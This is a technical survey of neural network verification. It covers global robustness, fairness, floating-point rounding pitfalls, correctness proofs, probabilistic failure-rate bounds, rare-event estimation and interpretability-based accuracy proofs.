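| Confident answers (softmax) | TwoSafe | 300 | 5 | small part of the box | approximate | 1.9 h | proved for δ = 0.001, κ = 0.7, possibly vacuously |
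| Monotonicity | Slope check | 100 | not given | full box | exact | under 4 s | proved |
| Lipschitz constant | ExLipBaB | 44 | not given | all real inputs | exact | 10.9 h | found 10,802 |
| Certified answers keep their class | Certifier in Dafny | 1,024 | 784 | all real inputs | approximate | 17 min | proved; certifies 95.7% of test images at radius 0.3 |

The table helps to reconcile two claims that seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues report meaningful bounds for networks with more than 5,000 neurons, but these are approximate bounds on how far the scores can change. Four years later, Athavale and colleagues wrote that verifiers of global robustness could handle at most tens of neurons. They were describing an earlier method that used a complete solver to check whether confident answers keep their class. Their claim does not account for VHAGaR, but it matches the exact results for output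 change, which cover networks of at most 32 neurons.

The number of neurons an approximate method can handle means little unless its bound is useful. For example, multiplying the layer norms gives a sound bound on the sensitivity of a ReLU network of almost any size, but the bound may be too large to rule anything out. An exact method either gives the true answer or runs out of time, so its limits are easier to see.

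The size of the domain matters just as much. The network in SABRE has the most neurons in the table (9,518), but the domain is only a small box around one image.

These results support a narrower claim than Boetius and Leue's. Whole-domain proofs are feasible for some useful networks with tens to thousands of neurons, most reliably when the developers trained the network with the property in mind. This can be enough in practice. The particle classifier in Athavale and colleagues' tests has only 80 ReLUs because it must run on specialised hardware at CERN under strict time limits, and wearable devices need small networks for similar reasons. The results don't show that whole-domain proofs are feasible for an arbitrary image classifier.

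### What the researchers themselves concluded

Urban and colleagues were more cautious than Boetius and Leue, who cite them optimistically. They wrote that verifying global properties such as causal fairness is "still a long way from being practical", and that their method, Libra, brings it closer. They expected Libra to be useful for tasks from quick checks during development to formal audits before deployment. The two views are compatible if "feasible" means that someone has verified such properties and "practical" means that developers can rely on the verification.

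Verifiers for local properties can't be applied directly to fairness, which requires a global check, but they can be reused indirectly. Libra's forward pass can use DeepPoly, an analysis designed for local robustness, because Libra first cuts the domain into pieces small enough for DeepPoly to work well. The two-copy encoding is another way to reuse local verifiers. Biswas and Rajan's claim that such verifiers can't be used for fairness is therefore true only of direct use.

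The researchers who published in 2026 still describe the field as young. Fukuda and colleagues call verifying properties that compare several runs of a network "much underexplored" compared with local robustness. Athavale and colleagues describe a tension between the strength of a guarantee and the size of network a tool can handle, and call their method a first step towards resolving it.

If global robustness is underexplored, it is unclear how much of the difficulty would disappear with more work. Local robustness has had an annual competition since 2020, and its shared test problems let researchers see which ideas help. Athavale and colleagues note that global robustness has no standard set of benchmarks. Each group therefore chooses its own networks, domains and properties, which makes it hard to measure progress and easy to miss a competing method.

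### How far ahead is local verification?

Local verifiers can handle much larger networks. The most successful, α,β-CROWN, which Boetius and Leue recommended for their construction, won the annual competition every year from 2021 to 2024. It runs on graphics processors and can bound thousands of subproblems at once. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that α,β-CROWN's main limit is memory, because the weights and the coefficients of the bounds normally have to fit on a single processor.

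They spread the work over two processors with 48 gigabytes of memory each. One of their tests computed bounds for a network with 4,096 inputs and a hidden layer of 262,144 ReLUs, where each input value could change by up to 0.01. This network has 45 times as many neurons as the largest one that Wang and colleagues analysed. However, this was a test of memory use on a network with a single hidden layer, and computing bounds is much easier than using them to prove a useful property.

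The 2024 competition produced a more informative result, a complete proof for a large residual network, which is a deep design for image recognition. The network sorts small colour photographs into the 100 classes of the CIFAR-100 dataset. The available results for the whole input domain are far weaker, even on CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes.

The successful proof used a method in which each processor stores only part of the weights. The processors assemble each layer's full weights just before they need them and discard them afterwards. The bounds are bit-for-bit identical to those from one processor. On wide networks, the method reduced peak memory use by 34% to 39%.

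More processors would help less with global properties. Vorobyov and Ilyushin found that during branch and bound, α,β-CROWN used most of the memory to store the adjustable slopes of the lines beneath each ReLU. Two copies of a network can share weights, but each needs its own slopes. The domain is still the larger obstacle, because far more ReLUs can switch on or off over all possible images than around a single photograph.

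### What would have to change for large language models?

A large language model is a transformer, a type of network that repeatedly combines information from different positions in a text. It does this using softmax and by multiplying input-dependent values together, so fixing which neurons are active doesn't make the network linear. The software library behind α,β-CROWN can still compute sound bounds for transformers, but it's unclear whether they would be tight enough to prove anything about a large language model.

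Scale is the most obvious problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 96 layers with 49,152 feed-forward neurons each, or about 4.7 million in total. A verifier has to bound the value of each neuron at every position in the text, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) requires bounds on 4.7 billion values. This is about 800,000 times as many as in the digit network with 5,824 neurons.

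Depth makes the problem worse, because slack in one layer's bounds carries over to the next. One of Vorobyov and Ilyushin's methods saves memory by using plain intervals for some of the hidden layers, which ignores how neurons depend on one another. In their experiments on digit networks with 256 neurons per layer, this changed the final bounds by less than a millionth with two layers, by up to 5.6 with four, and by up to 792 with six. Better methods lose much less per layer, but a language model has many more layers. It also generates text one token at a time and reads each new token as input, so a proof about a whole answer would have to cover hundreds of consecutive runs.

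The input domain would also need different treatment. Text is made of separate tokens, and GPT-3's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰¹ prompts of 1,000 tokens, too many to check one by one. A verifier could instead define a box that encloses the lists of numbers representing the tokens. The box would contain every prompt, but also a vast number of inputs that correspond to no text, and a proof would have to hold for those too.

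Guarantees are more realistic for much narrower domains. If a developer fixes all but one token of the prompt, they can run the model on all 50,257 possibilities and check each answer without a verifier. With three free tokens, there are 1.3 × 10¹⁴ possible prompts. A verifier would then be useful if it could rule out large groups of tokens at once, as Libra does with groups of applicants.

The best whole-domain results also suggest training the model so that it is easy to verify, for example by keeping its sensitivity low in every layer. This reduces accuracy only slightly for small classifiers of handwritten digits. But when Wang and colleagues trained a network this way on colour photographs, it lost about six percentage points of accuracy and its bounds were still loose. A language model would have to keep its abilities under much tighter restrictions.

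## What does a proof over all inputs leave out?

A network that gives the same output for every input is useless, but it satisfies almost every property in the previous sections. It is globally robust with ε = 0 for every δ, causally fair, and monotone in every input, and its Lipschitz constant is 0. If it gives its answer with a confidence of 0.99, it also keeps its confident answers at every threshold κ below 0.99, and not vacuously, since its confidence is above the threshold on every input.

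A quick way to test a specification is to check whether a constant network, which gives the same output for every input, satisfies it. If it does, the specification doesn't require any answer to be right. For this reason, Bunel, Dvijotham and colleagues call robustness and fairness partial specifications in *Verified Neural Compressed Sensing* (2024).

Test accuracy is usually reported next to the proof to rule out constant networks, which give the same answer for every input. But this checks correctness only on the test set, even though the proof of stability covers the whole domain. Wang and colleagues' cruise-control argument had the same weakness, because its figure for the error on clean images came from a dataset.

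### Specifying the right answer

Proving correctness requires defining the right answer for every input, which nobody can do directly for photographs. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) defined it from the state of the world instead of the image. In their simulated scene, a camera at a fixed height looks along a straight road with a centre line and two side lines. The camera can be up to about 2 metres to either side of the centre line and can turn up to 60° either way. A small convolutional network estimates the camera's offset and angle from a 32 by 32 pixel greyscale image.

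Working out the position from an image is hard, but computing the image from a position takes only simple geometry. The correct answer for each computed image is therefore known, because it is the position used to compute that image.

The Tiler algorithm divides the possible positions into 960,000 cells, each about half a centimetre by 0.1°. For each cell, it calculates how much each pixel can vary as the camera moves within it, which gives a small box of images. A mixed-integer program then finds the network's lowest and highest estimates over that box. If a cell covers offsets from 10.0 to 10.1 and the estimates range from 9.8 to 10.6, the error in that cell is at most 0.6, the difference between the highest estimate and the lowest true offset.

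Tiler took about 15 hours on 40 processors to prove that the network's error never exceeds 63 centimetres in offset or 7.13° in angle. For 99% of positions, the offset error is at most 13 centimetres. Yang and Rinard sampled positions and found errors of 46 centimetres and 4.08°, so most of the proved error comes from the network rather than from loose bounds. A network that always output "centre of the road" would be wrong by up to 2 metres.

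If the camera's height could also vary, and Tiler divided it into 100 steps, there would be 96 million cells.

Bunel and colleagues proved correctness with no tolerance for error on compressed sensing, the task of recovering a long list of numbers, most of them zero, from fewer measurements. Each measurement is a weighted sum of the numbers. Their longest lists have 50 numbers, of which exactly five are non-zero, and the non-zero ones lie between a known minimum and 1. The network computes a score for each position, which should be positive if the number there is non-zero and negative if it is zero. Once the positions of the non-zero numbers are known, solving linear equations gives their values.

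There are about 2.1 million ways to place five non-zero numbers among 50 positions (the paper's figure of 2.1 billion is an error). The verifier bounds the scores for many placements at once. Where a bound is too loose, it splits the problem by which position holds the next non-zero number. It proved every network in these experiments correct, taking from seconds to hours. Proofs took longer when there were fewer measurements, probably because the network then has to compute a less linear function.

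For lists of 30 numbers and 15 measurements, the network is right every time, while basis pursuit, a standard algorithm for this task, gets at least one list wrong. The comparison slightly favours the network because basis pursuit doesn't use the minimum size of the non-zero numbers.

The guarantee assumes exact measurements and a list with exactly five non-zero numbers, so it doesn't cover a list with six. If the weights used in the measurements change, someone has to train and verify a new network.

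Both tasks reverse a process that people can compute forwards, from a position to an image or from a list to its measurements. The forward process gives the right answer for every input. No comparable process generates all photographs of dogs, or all loan applications together with the decisions they deserve. I expect full-correctness proofs to remain limited to tasks where someone can write down such a process.

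### Which inputs belong in the domain?

A box of pixel values is easy to define, but almost every image in it looks like television static. A single failure on static disproves a property over the whole box, even if the property holds for every picture a camera could take. Requiring the property over the whole box can therefore be much stricter than the application needs, as it was for rotated digits in Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's tests.

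A box can also be too small, because a proof doesn't cover inputs outside it. One simple fix is to clip each input to the box's limits before it reaches the network. Clipping never moves two inputs further apart or reverses their order, so proofs of robustness and monotonicity then hold for every possible reading. Proofs of correctness don't carry over in the same way. If the limit is 100 metres and the sensor reads 150, the network receives 100 and gives the answer for that distance, which may be wrong for 150.

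Yang and Rinard's domain contains only images that the simulated camera can produce, so an image of static can't be a counterexample to their property. The domain also excludes nearly everything a real camera would record. The sky in their scene is always black and fills the top half of the image. A cloud, a street lamp or one noisy pixel in that half puts an image outside the domain.

Yang and Rinard know of no efficient way to determine whether the camera could have produced a given image. They suggest instead checking whether the image lies in one of Tiler's boxes, which is easy. If it does, the network's estimate is within the proved error of every position in that box's cell. Otherwise, the system can detect that it has no guarantee and hand over to a person or a simpler controller.

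In this scene, the check would reject any image with noise in the sky, because every box allows only black there. A developer could widen the boxes to allow for noise, but the network's estimates would then vary more within each box and the proved error bound would rise. When choosing the domain, a developer has to balance the risk of missing inputs that occur against including inputs that never do.

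### When the required label is wrong

Local robustness requires a network to give every nearby image the original's label, even if that label no longer fits. A handwritten 0 may already look a little like a 6, and a small change can make the resemblance stronger. A network that then labels the changed image a 6 violates the property, even though the label is reasonable.

In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues estimated how often this happens. They collected counterexamples from the verifier α,β-CROWN and compared the network's answers with those of an ensemble of other classifiers. They counted an answer as acceptable if about 30% of the ensemble gave it. For two networks, both with δ = 0.03, they also inspected the counterexamples themselves, without outside experts.

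| Network | Counterexamples | Answer acceptable to the ensemble | Answer acceptable on inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 695 | 48 (6.9%) | 79 (11.4%) |
| Colour photographs | 615 | 12 (2.0%) | 35 (5.7%) |

The paper reports 12.86% for the digits on inspection, but its own counts work out to 11.4%. It presents the ensemble's percentages as rates for the two datasets, although they come from only these two networks. Over all six networks in the experiment, the counts work out to 5.7% for digits and 3.4% for photographs.

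Afzal and colleagues then relaxed the property so that the network may give any label that the ensemble accepts for the original image. On the digit network, this lowered the share of disputed counterexamples from 11.4% to 3.2%, but the number of images the verifier proved robust rose only from 294 to 307, out of about 1,000. Most of the original counterexamples were real mistakes, and most images with a counterexample under the strict property still had one under the relaxed property.

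Disputed labels explain few of the failures close to real images. They would probably matter more over the whole input domain, which also contains blends of two digits and static that has no correct label. The global properties in earlier sections avoid this problem because they only constrain how the network's answers relate to one another, without specifying which answer is correct. A network that gives the same answer for every input can therefore satisfy them.

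### Proofs about real numbers, programs that round

Most proofs treat the network as a formula over the real numbers, but the program that runs uses floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and rounds after each operation. With 32-bit numbers, 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 comes out as 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. With 64-bit numbers, the result is 1. The order of operations matters too, since subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1 in both formats.

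Rounding can break a property that holds in exact arithmetic. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the activation function x/(|x| + 1). In exact arithmetic, SoftSign always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.00000286. The second denominator should be 16.00000286, but the computer rounds it up to about 16.00000381, which outweighs the rise in the numerator.

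Proofs about trained networks have also failed in this way. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested the complete verifier MIPVerify on networks that classify digits and colour photographs. They looked for images that MIPVerify had certified as robust but that the network, running in the widely used library PyTorch, misclassified after a permitted change. They succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 starting images and five ways of carrying out the same calculation for each.

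Jia and Rinard deliberately looked for cases where the proof only just succeeded, so this is not a failure rate for ordinary images. CROWN, an incomplete verifier, could not certify any of the borderline digit images they tried. The slack in its over-approximation happened to protect it from rounding errors here. But they also built a network for which CROWN's certificate was false, so slack alone doesn't guarantee a correct certificate.

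In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) designed networks whose behaviour changes with the arithmetic used to run them. One of their digit classifiers was 98.11% accurate with 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate with 32-bit arithmetic. They tested eight verifiers, and every one missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks. Using exact arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't solve this, because the verifier would still analyse a different network from the one that runs.

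These networks were sabotaged, and the risk is much smaller for a developer who trains and deploys their own network. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) measured this risk for Tobler and colleagues' machine-checked certifier, which assumes exact arithmetic in the network. On their three image classifiers, he found false certificates only for radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. He also searched around every certified test image at the radii people use in practice, from 0.141 to 0.3, and found no false certificates.

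The result changed when Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors. The altered digit classifier was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. At least 24 of those certificates were false, as were at least 370 (7.9%) of the certificates for the altered CIFAR-10 network. The certifier can't distinguish the altered networks from the originals, because in exact arithmetic they are almost the same.

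### Making room for rounding

A proof can allow for rounding if the rounding error has a known bound. Suppose rounding never changes an output by more than r. If a proof shows that two exact outputs are within ε of each other, the computed outputs are within ε + 2r. If it shows that the exact output never falls, the computed output never falls by more than 2r. For SoftSign, the fall in the example is about 0.00000006, which would matter in few applications.

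The allowance for rounding error has to be separate from the Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz bound on the change in output shrinks to zero as two inputs approach each other, but rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close they are. Murray's own certifier therefore keeps the constant for exact arithmetic and adds a bound on the rounding error for every input within the certified radius. It also checks that no number becomes too large for the number format.

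The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray's searches had refuted, and it takes milliseconds per input. The extra requirement eliminated few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the rounding more precisely before deployment recovered most of them. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the program that runs is unverified Python. The method also requires activation functions that cause no rounding, such as ReLU, so it can't be used with sigmoids.

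Another option is to change the network's arithmetic. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed steps, so the program can round away any numerical error and match the verifier's calculation exactly. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, and recommend environments that always perform operations in the same order. If none of this is practical, a proof should at least state which implementations it covers, as Jia and Rinard propose.

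### Checking the code itself

One could verify the program directly instead of correcting a proof about the formula. General-purpose software verifiers already check C programs, including their floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, which contains 912 small verification problems with known answers. The problems range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and 450 of the 912 properties are true.

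With 15 minutes of processor time per problem, the average verifier answered 11% of the problems correctly and 3% incorrectly, and reached no verdict on the rest. It solved 42% of the problems on single layers, but less than 10% in each category of whole networks. CBMC solved the most problems, 371, but raised 121 false alarms. ESBMC solved 162 without any errors. PeSCo declared ten unsafe programs safe, which is a more dangerous mistake than a false alarm.

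Manino and colleagues took some of their test problems from the annual competition for neural network verifiers, which reason about exact arithmetic. They translated these networks into C and reran the known counterexamples. The counterexamples still worked for 206 of 208 properties, so rounding rarely invalidated them. They had no similar test for the proofs and had to take those on trust.

Floating-point numbers do help verification in one way, because there are finitely many of them. A single 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to test them all. Manino and colleagues did this to establish the right answers for activation functions and for small networks with one input. For such a network, exhaustive testing is a proof about the actual program that runs. But two inputs already have about 2 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and a 28-by-28-pixel image with 256 brightness levels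 has about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible versions.

Known answers also help catch errors in the verifiers. Manino and colleagues ran old versions of ESBMC, a verifier they help develop, and found that those from 2022 and 2023 had wrongly reported many programs as safe. The cause was a mistake in how ESBMC implemented k-induction, a technique for reasoning about loops. Nobody had noticed it until the first edition of the benchmark appeared. The number of wrong verdicts then fell from 295 to zero in the 2024 version, rose to ten in 2025, and returned to zero in 2026.

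## What can be promised when a complete proof is out of reach?

If nobody can prove that a network has a property for every input, or if a counterexample shows that it doesn't, a developer can still make a weaker promise about how often the network fails. Researchers have worked on three such promises:

- A proved bound on the share of failures. If inputs follow a stated probability distribution, the network fails on, say, between 0.1% and 0.3% of them.
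- A statistical bound. The network's results on a random sample put its failure rate below, say, 0.3%, by a method that gives a false bound for at most 5% of samples.
- A proved bound on average accuracy. The network gives the right answer on at least, say, 95% of all possible inputs.

A proof that a network is at least 95% accurate also proves that at most 5% of its answers are wrong, but it requires a definition of the right answer for every input. Researchers have obtained such proofs by working out how the network computes its answers.

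### Proving how often a network fails

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents PV, an algorithm that computes lower and upper limits on the probability that an input satisfies a property. PV divides the input domain into boxes and bounds the network's output on each. If the property holds throughout a box, PV adds that box's probability to the lower limit. If the property fails throughout the box, PV subtracts the probability from the upper limit, which starts at 100%. It then divides the undecided boxes again, starting with the most probable ones.

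The small network from the first section outputs x₁ plus the larger of its two inputs. Suppose the output should not exceed 1 and every point in the square is equally likely. Cutting the square into quarters settles three of them. The output meets the limit when both inputs are below 0.5 and exceeds it whenever x₁ is above 0.5. The quarter with a small x₁ and a large x₂ remains undecided, so between 25% and 50% of inputs meet the limit. Cutting that quarter into four settles two of the pieces and narrows the range to between 31.25% and 43.75%. The exact share is 37.5%.

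PV can also check properties that combine several probabilities. One is demographic parity, a form of group fairness that requires the approval rate for a disadvantaged group to be at least a certain fraction, commonly 80%, of the rate for an advantaged group. Suppose PV has placed the rate for women between 30% and 34% and the rate for men between 36% and 40%. The ratio could be anything from 0.75 to 0.94, so PV has to continue. If it narrows the ranges to 32–33% and 37–38%, the ratio is at least 0.84, which proves parity. Withholding the sensitive attribute from the network guarantees causal fairness but not demographic parity, because the network may use other inputs as stand-ins for it.

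Boetius and colleagues tested PV on networks that predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For networks with ten neurons and up to seven inputs, PV took less than 30 minutes to determine whether parity between the sexes held. With eight inputs, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values, it did not finish within an hour. Network size affected the running time much less. With four inputs, PV took about as long for 10,000 neurons as for ten, although the larger networks performed no better and may have learned equally simple decision boundaries. The probabilities came from a statistical model fitted to the census data, so the parity results apply to the population described by that model, which may differ from the real one.

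To assess safety, they measured how often three of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks violate a property from the Reluplex paper when all inputs in the tested box are equally likely. The table compares PV's proved limits with another tool's exact rates and with a statistical tool's upper limits, which hold with 99.9% confidence.

| Network | Exact rate | PV after 10 s | PV after 1 min | PV after 1 h | Statistical upper limit |
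|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.17–2.92% | 0.61–2.26% | 1.12–1.75% | 3.61% (65 s) |
| N4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0–3.31% | 0–1.55% | 0.08–0.29% | 0.73% (20 s) |
| N5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 0.90–4.13% | 1.55–3.10% | 1.97–2.57% | 4.52% (57 s) |

An ordinary verifier would report only that all three networks violate the property, even though one violates it almost 15 times as often as another. For two of the networks, PV also proved a tighter upper bound in ten seconds than the statistical tool reached in about a minute.

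In theory, measuring a failure rate is harder than finding a failure. The problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle like 3-SAT, not just determining whether one exists. In practice, the main obstacle is the network's number of inputs, since covering a box with many dimensions takes a huge number of smaller boxes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses test runs to place the cuts between boxes near the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs, which makes the search up to ten times as fast as basic branch and bound.

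*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on whether a ReLU is active instead of cutting the input box. Wang and Tsiotras report better results than earlier methods on problems with many inputs, including image classifiers. But the pieces produced by these splits aren't boxes, so their probabilities are harder to compute. For distributions other than the Gaussian (the bell curve), they suggest either integration or random sampling, but with sampling the bound is no longer certain.

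### What a sample can show

Suppose a network passes n tests on inputs drawn independently from the distribution of interest. If its failure rate is p, the probability of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With any higher failure rate, the sample would have contained a failure more than 95% of the time. So 1,000 passes and no failures put the rate below 0.3% with 95% confidence, whatever the network's size or design.

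The drawback is that ruling out rare failures takes many tests. Showing that a failure rate is below one in a billion takes three billion tests without a failure. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that a sample of ordinary size can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because it will almost always contain no failures at either rate.

*gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) uses sampling to measure robustness separately for each class. It estimates the probability that the score for a class changes by less than ε when a random image of that class is given a random change of at most δ per pixel. It takes 100 images and tries random changes to each one that the network classifies correctly. It fits a bell curve to the results to estimate how often the score changes by ε or more, then averages over the images.

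The study tested a CIFAR-10 network with about 800,000 parameters, using δ = 0.04 and ε = 0.07. Estimated robustness ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes, and each class took less than 21 minutes. The study puts the chance that an estimate is wrong by more than 5 percentage points at 0.16% or less. But that margin is more than ten times the gap between the best and worst classes, so the results don't support the study's conclusion that aeroplanes are significantly more robust. The aeroplane images also showed only one type of aircraft, the Airbus A320.

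Even the 5-point margin is doubtful. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a sample is likely to be from the true average, given the range that each value can take. Levy and colleagues estimated this range from the sample itself, as five standard deviations in each direction. The only range known in advance is 0 to 1, and for 100 images the inequality then limits the chance of a larger error to

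2 exp(−2 × 100 × 0.05²) ≈ 1.21.

Since no probability exceeds 1, this excludes nothing. About 740 images per class would lower the limit to 5%.

### Estimating very rare failures

*Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed set of images with a probabilistic program, which makes random choices to produce new examples of a class. The program in the paper draws handwritten characters from 50 classes. It can produce any number of images, and they look like handwriting, whereas most images in a pixel box look like static.

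Multi-level splitting estimates how often a small random change to a given character alters the predicted class, even when this happens only once in a billion changes, which is too rare for plain sampling to measure. The method starts with 200 randomly changed versions of the character and measures how far the original class leads its closest rival in each. It keeps the 20 versions with the smallest leads and copies them until there are 200 again. It then changes the copies at random, but rejects any change that raises the lead above the largest of those 20. Each round therefore reaches versions that are about a tenth as common as those in the previous round. If a rival overtakes the original class after eight rounds, the failure rate is about 10⁻⁸.

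Splitting took over 100 seconds per character, so to cover more characters, the full method, ACE, runs it on only 60. For each of the rest, ACE makes 200 random changes, records the mean and spread of the leads, and predicts the failure rate from the relationship it found in the first 60. The table gives the share of characters whose failure rate is at most a given threshold, with the standard deviation over 30 repetitions.

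| Method | Characters | Time | At most 10⁻⁵ | At most 10⁻¹⁰ | At most 10⁻¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 25 | 2.0 h | 96.7% ± 4.5 | no estimate | no estimate |
| Splitting only | 70 | 2.0 h | 94.9% ± 2.7 | 87.6% ± 3.5 | 76.4% ± 4.7 |
| ACE | 800 | 1.9 h | 95.0% ± 0.4 | 86.4% ± 0.9 | 73.5% ± 2.8 |

For about 5% of characters, then, more than one small random change in 100,000 alters the predicted class.

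The paper describes this as certification with a guaranteed limit on the error, but it derives that guarantee for plain sampling, and no theorem limits the error of ACE's predictions. ACE's low standard deviation shows that repeated runs give similar results, but they could all be wrong in the same direction. At 10⁻¹⁵, ACE's average is 2.9 points below the result from splitting alone. This gap is about three times the standard error, which suggests a slight bias.

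*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to language models with one, two or four layers. The goal is to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, for probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Text is hard to change in small steps, so the method changes the last layer's activations, the numbers from which the model computes its output. A distribution fitted to ordinary activations keeps the changes realistic, but the estimate is biased if the fit is poor for rare cases. The method was often more accurate than the best earlier one, which tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu note that an overestimate may be preferable if missing a dangerous output is worse than a false alarm.

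### Proving accuracy from an explanation

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved accuracy bounds for small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can find each model's exact accuracy by trying all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists, and the average over 151 models is 99.92%. Because this work grows exponentially with the length of the list, the researchers looked for shorter proofs, measuring proof length by the number of arithmetic operations.

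The researchers started with mechanistic interpretability, working out from a model's weights what algorithm it uses. Each of these models has one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information from the four positions. They found that a number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller would. The largest number therefore dominates the average, and the model copies it to the output.

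Knowing this structure makes a shorter proof possible. We can prove that the model is right on (5, 9, 60, 12) by checking only simpler lists with the same maximum, the same last number, and at most one other number, such as (5, 5, 60, 12) and (9, 9, 60, 12). This proof takes about four million times fewer operations than trying every list. But if the model fails on one of the simpler lists, the proof counts every list that depends on it as a failure, even if the model gets that list right, so the proved accuracy falls to 95.3%.

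Even shorter proofs use the worst case for each part of the model separately, which can make the bound much less precise. Suppose two parts are 0 and 10 in one case, and 10 and 0 in the other. Their sum is always 10, but adding their separate minimums gives a lower bound of 0. Gross and colleagues recover some of the lost precision by regrouping terms that depend on the same number before taking the minimum.

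| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every list | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.92% |
| Simpler lists only | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Separate worst cases, with regrouping | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |
| Separate worst cases, without regrouping | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 34.9% |

Researchers tried 102 kinds of proof. One of the weakest proofs guarantees a right answer on only about 57 of the 16.8 million possible input lists. The main obstacle is that the model deviates slightly from the explanation of how it works, in ways that follow no known pattern. These differences have little effect in the actual model, but a proof that doesn't multiply out the weights has to assume that the deviations combine in the worst possible way.

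A weak bound can also mean that the explanation is wrong. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied 100 networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Their proof starts from an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, then bounds how far the real network can differ from it. It guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks, but only about 0% for roughly half. Trying all 14,400 pairs shows that the networks are almost always right. Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks for which the proof failed don't fit the explanation. Where the proof works, it saves little time, since it takes 0.75 seconds and trying every pair takes 2.2.

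Researchers had to devise each of these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate them with a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activations in many layers using one shared list of features. The proof bounds the difference between this description and the real activations, one layer at a time. Each layer can multiply the existing error by up to its Lipschitz constant, and also adds new error. If every layer can double the error, an initial error of 0.01 can exceed 10 after ten layers. In experiments on a language model with 33 million parameters, the bounds were informative for single feed-forward layers but not for the whole model.

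### When the inputs change or someone attacks

A failure rate applies only to the input distribution it was calculated for. If the rate is at most u, and new conditions make no group of inputs more than c times as likely as before, the new rate is at most c × u. For network N4,9, PV's upper bound after an hour was 0.29%, so c = 10 would raise it to 2.9%, and c = 345 would raise it to about 100%, which guarantees nothing. Even the original 0.29% doesn't describe real encounters between aircraft, because they are not spread evenly over a box of inputs.

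Average accuracy can also hide errors on rare inputs. Gross and colleagues give every list of four numbers equal weight, and their models copy numbers reliably only above about 6. Lists with no number above 6 make up about 0.01% of the total, so they hardly affect the average, but someone who compares only small numbers could see many errors.

An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random, so a low failure rate offers little protection. Multi-level splitting produces examples of the failures it measures in less than two minutes per character, even when random trials would almost never find one. The method needs only the network's scores, so an attacker who can see them could use it too.

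PV's results can still help against an attacker because they identify where the network is safe. After an hour, PV had proved N4,9 safe in boxes covering 99.71% of the tested domain. A system could use the network only for inputs in those boxes and pass all others to a simpler controller. An attacker could then force the system to use the simpler controller, but could not make the network violate the property. A sample can't support such a rule because it doesn't prove any region safe.
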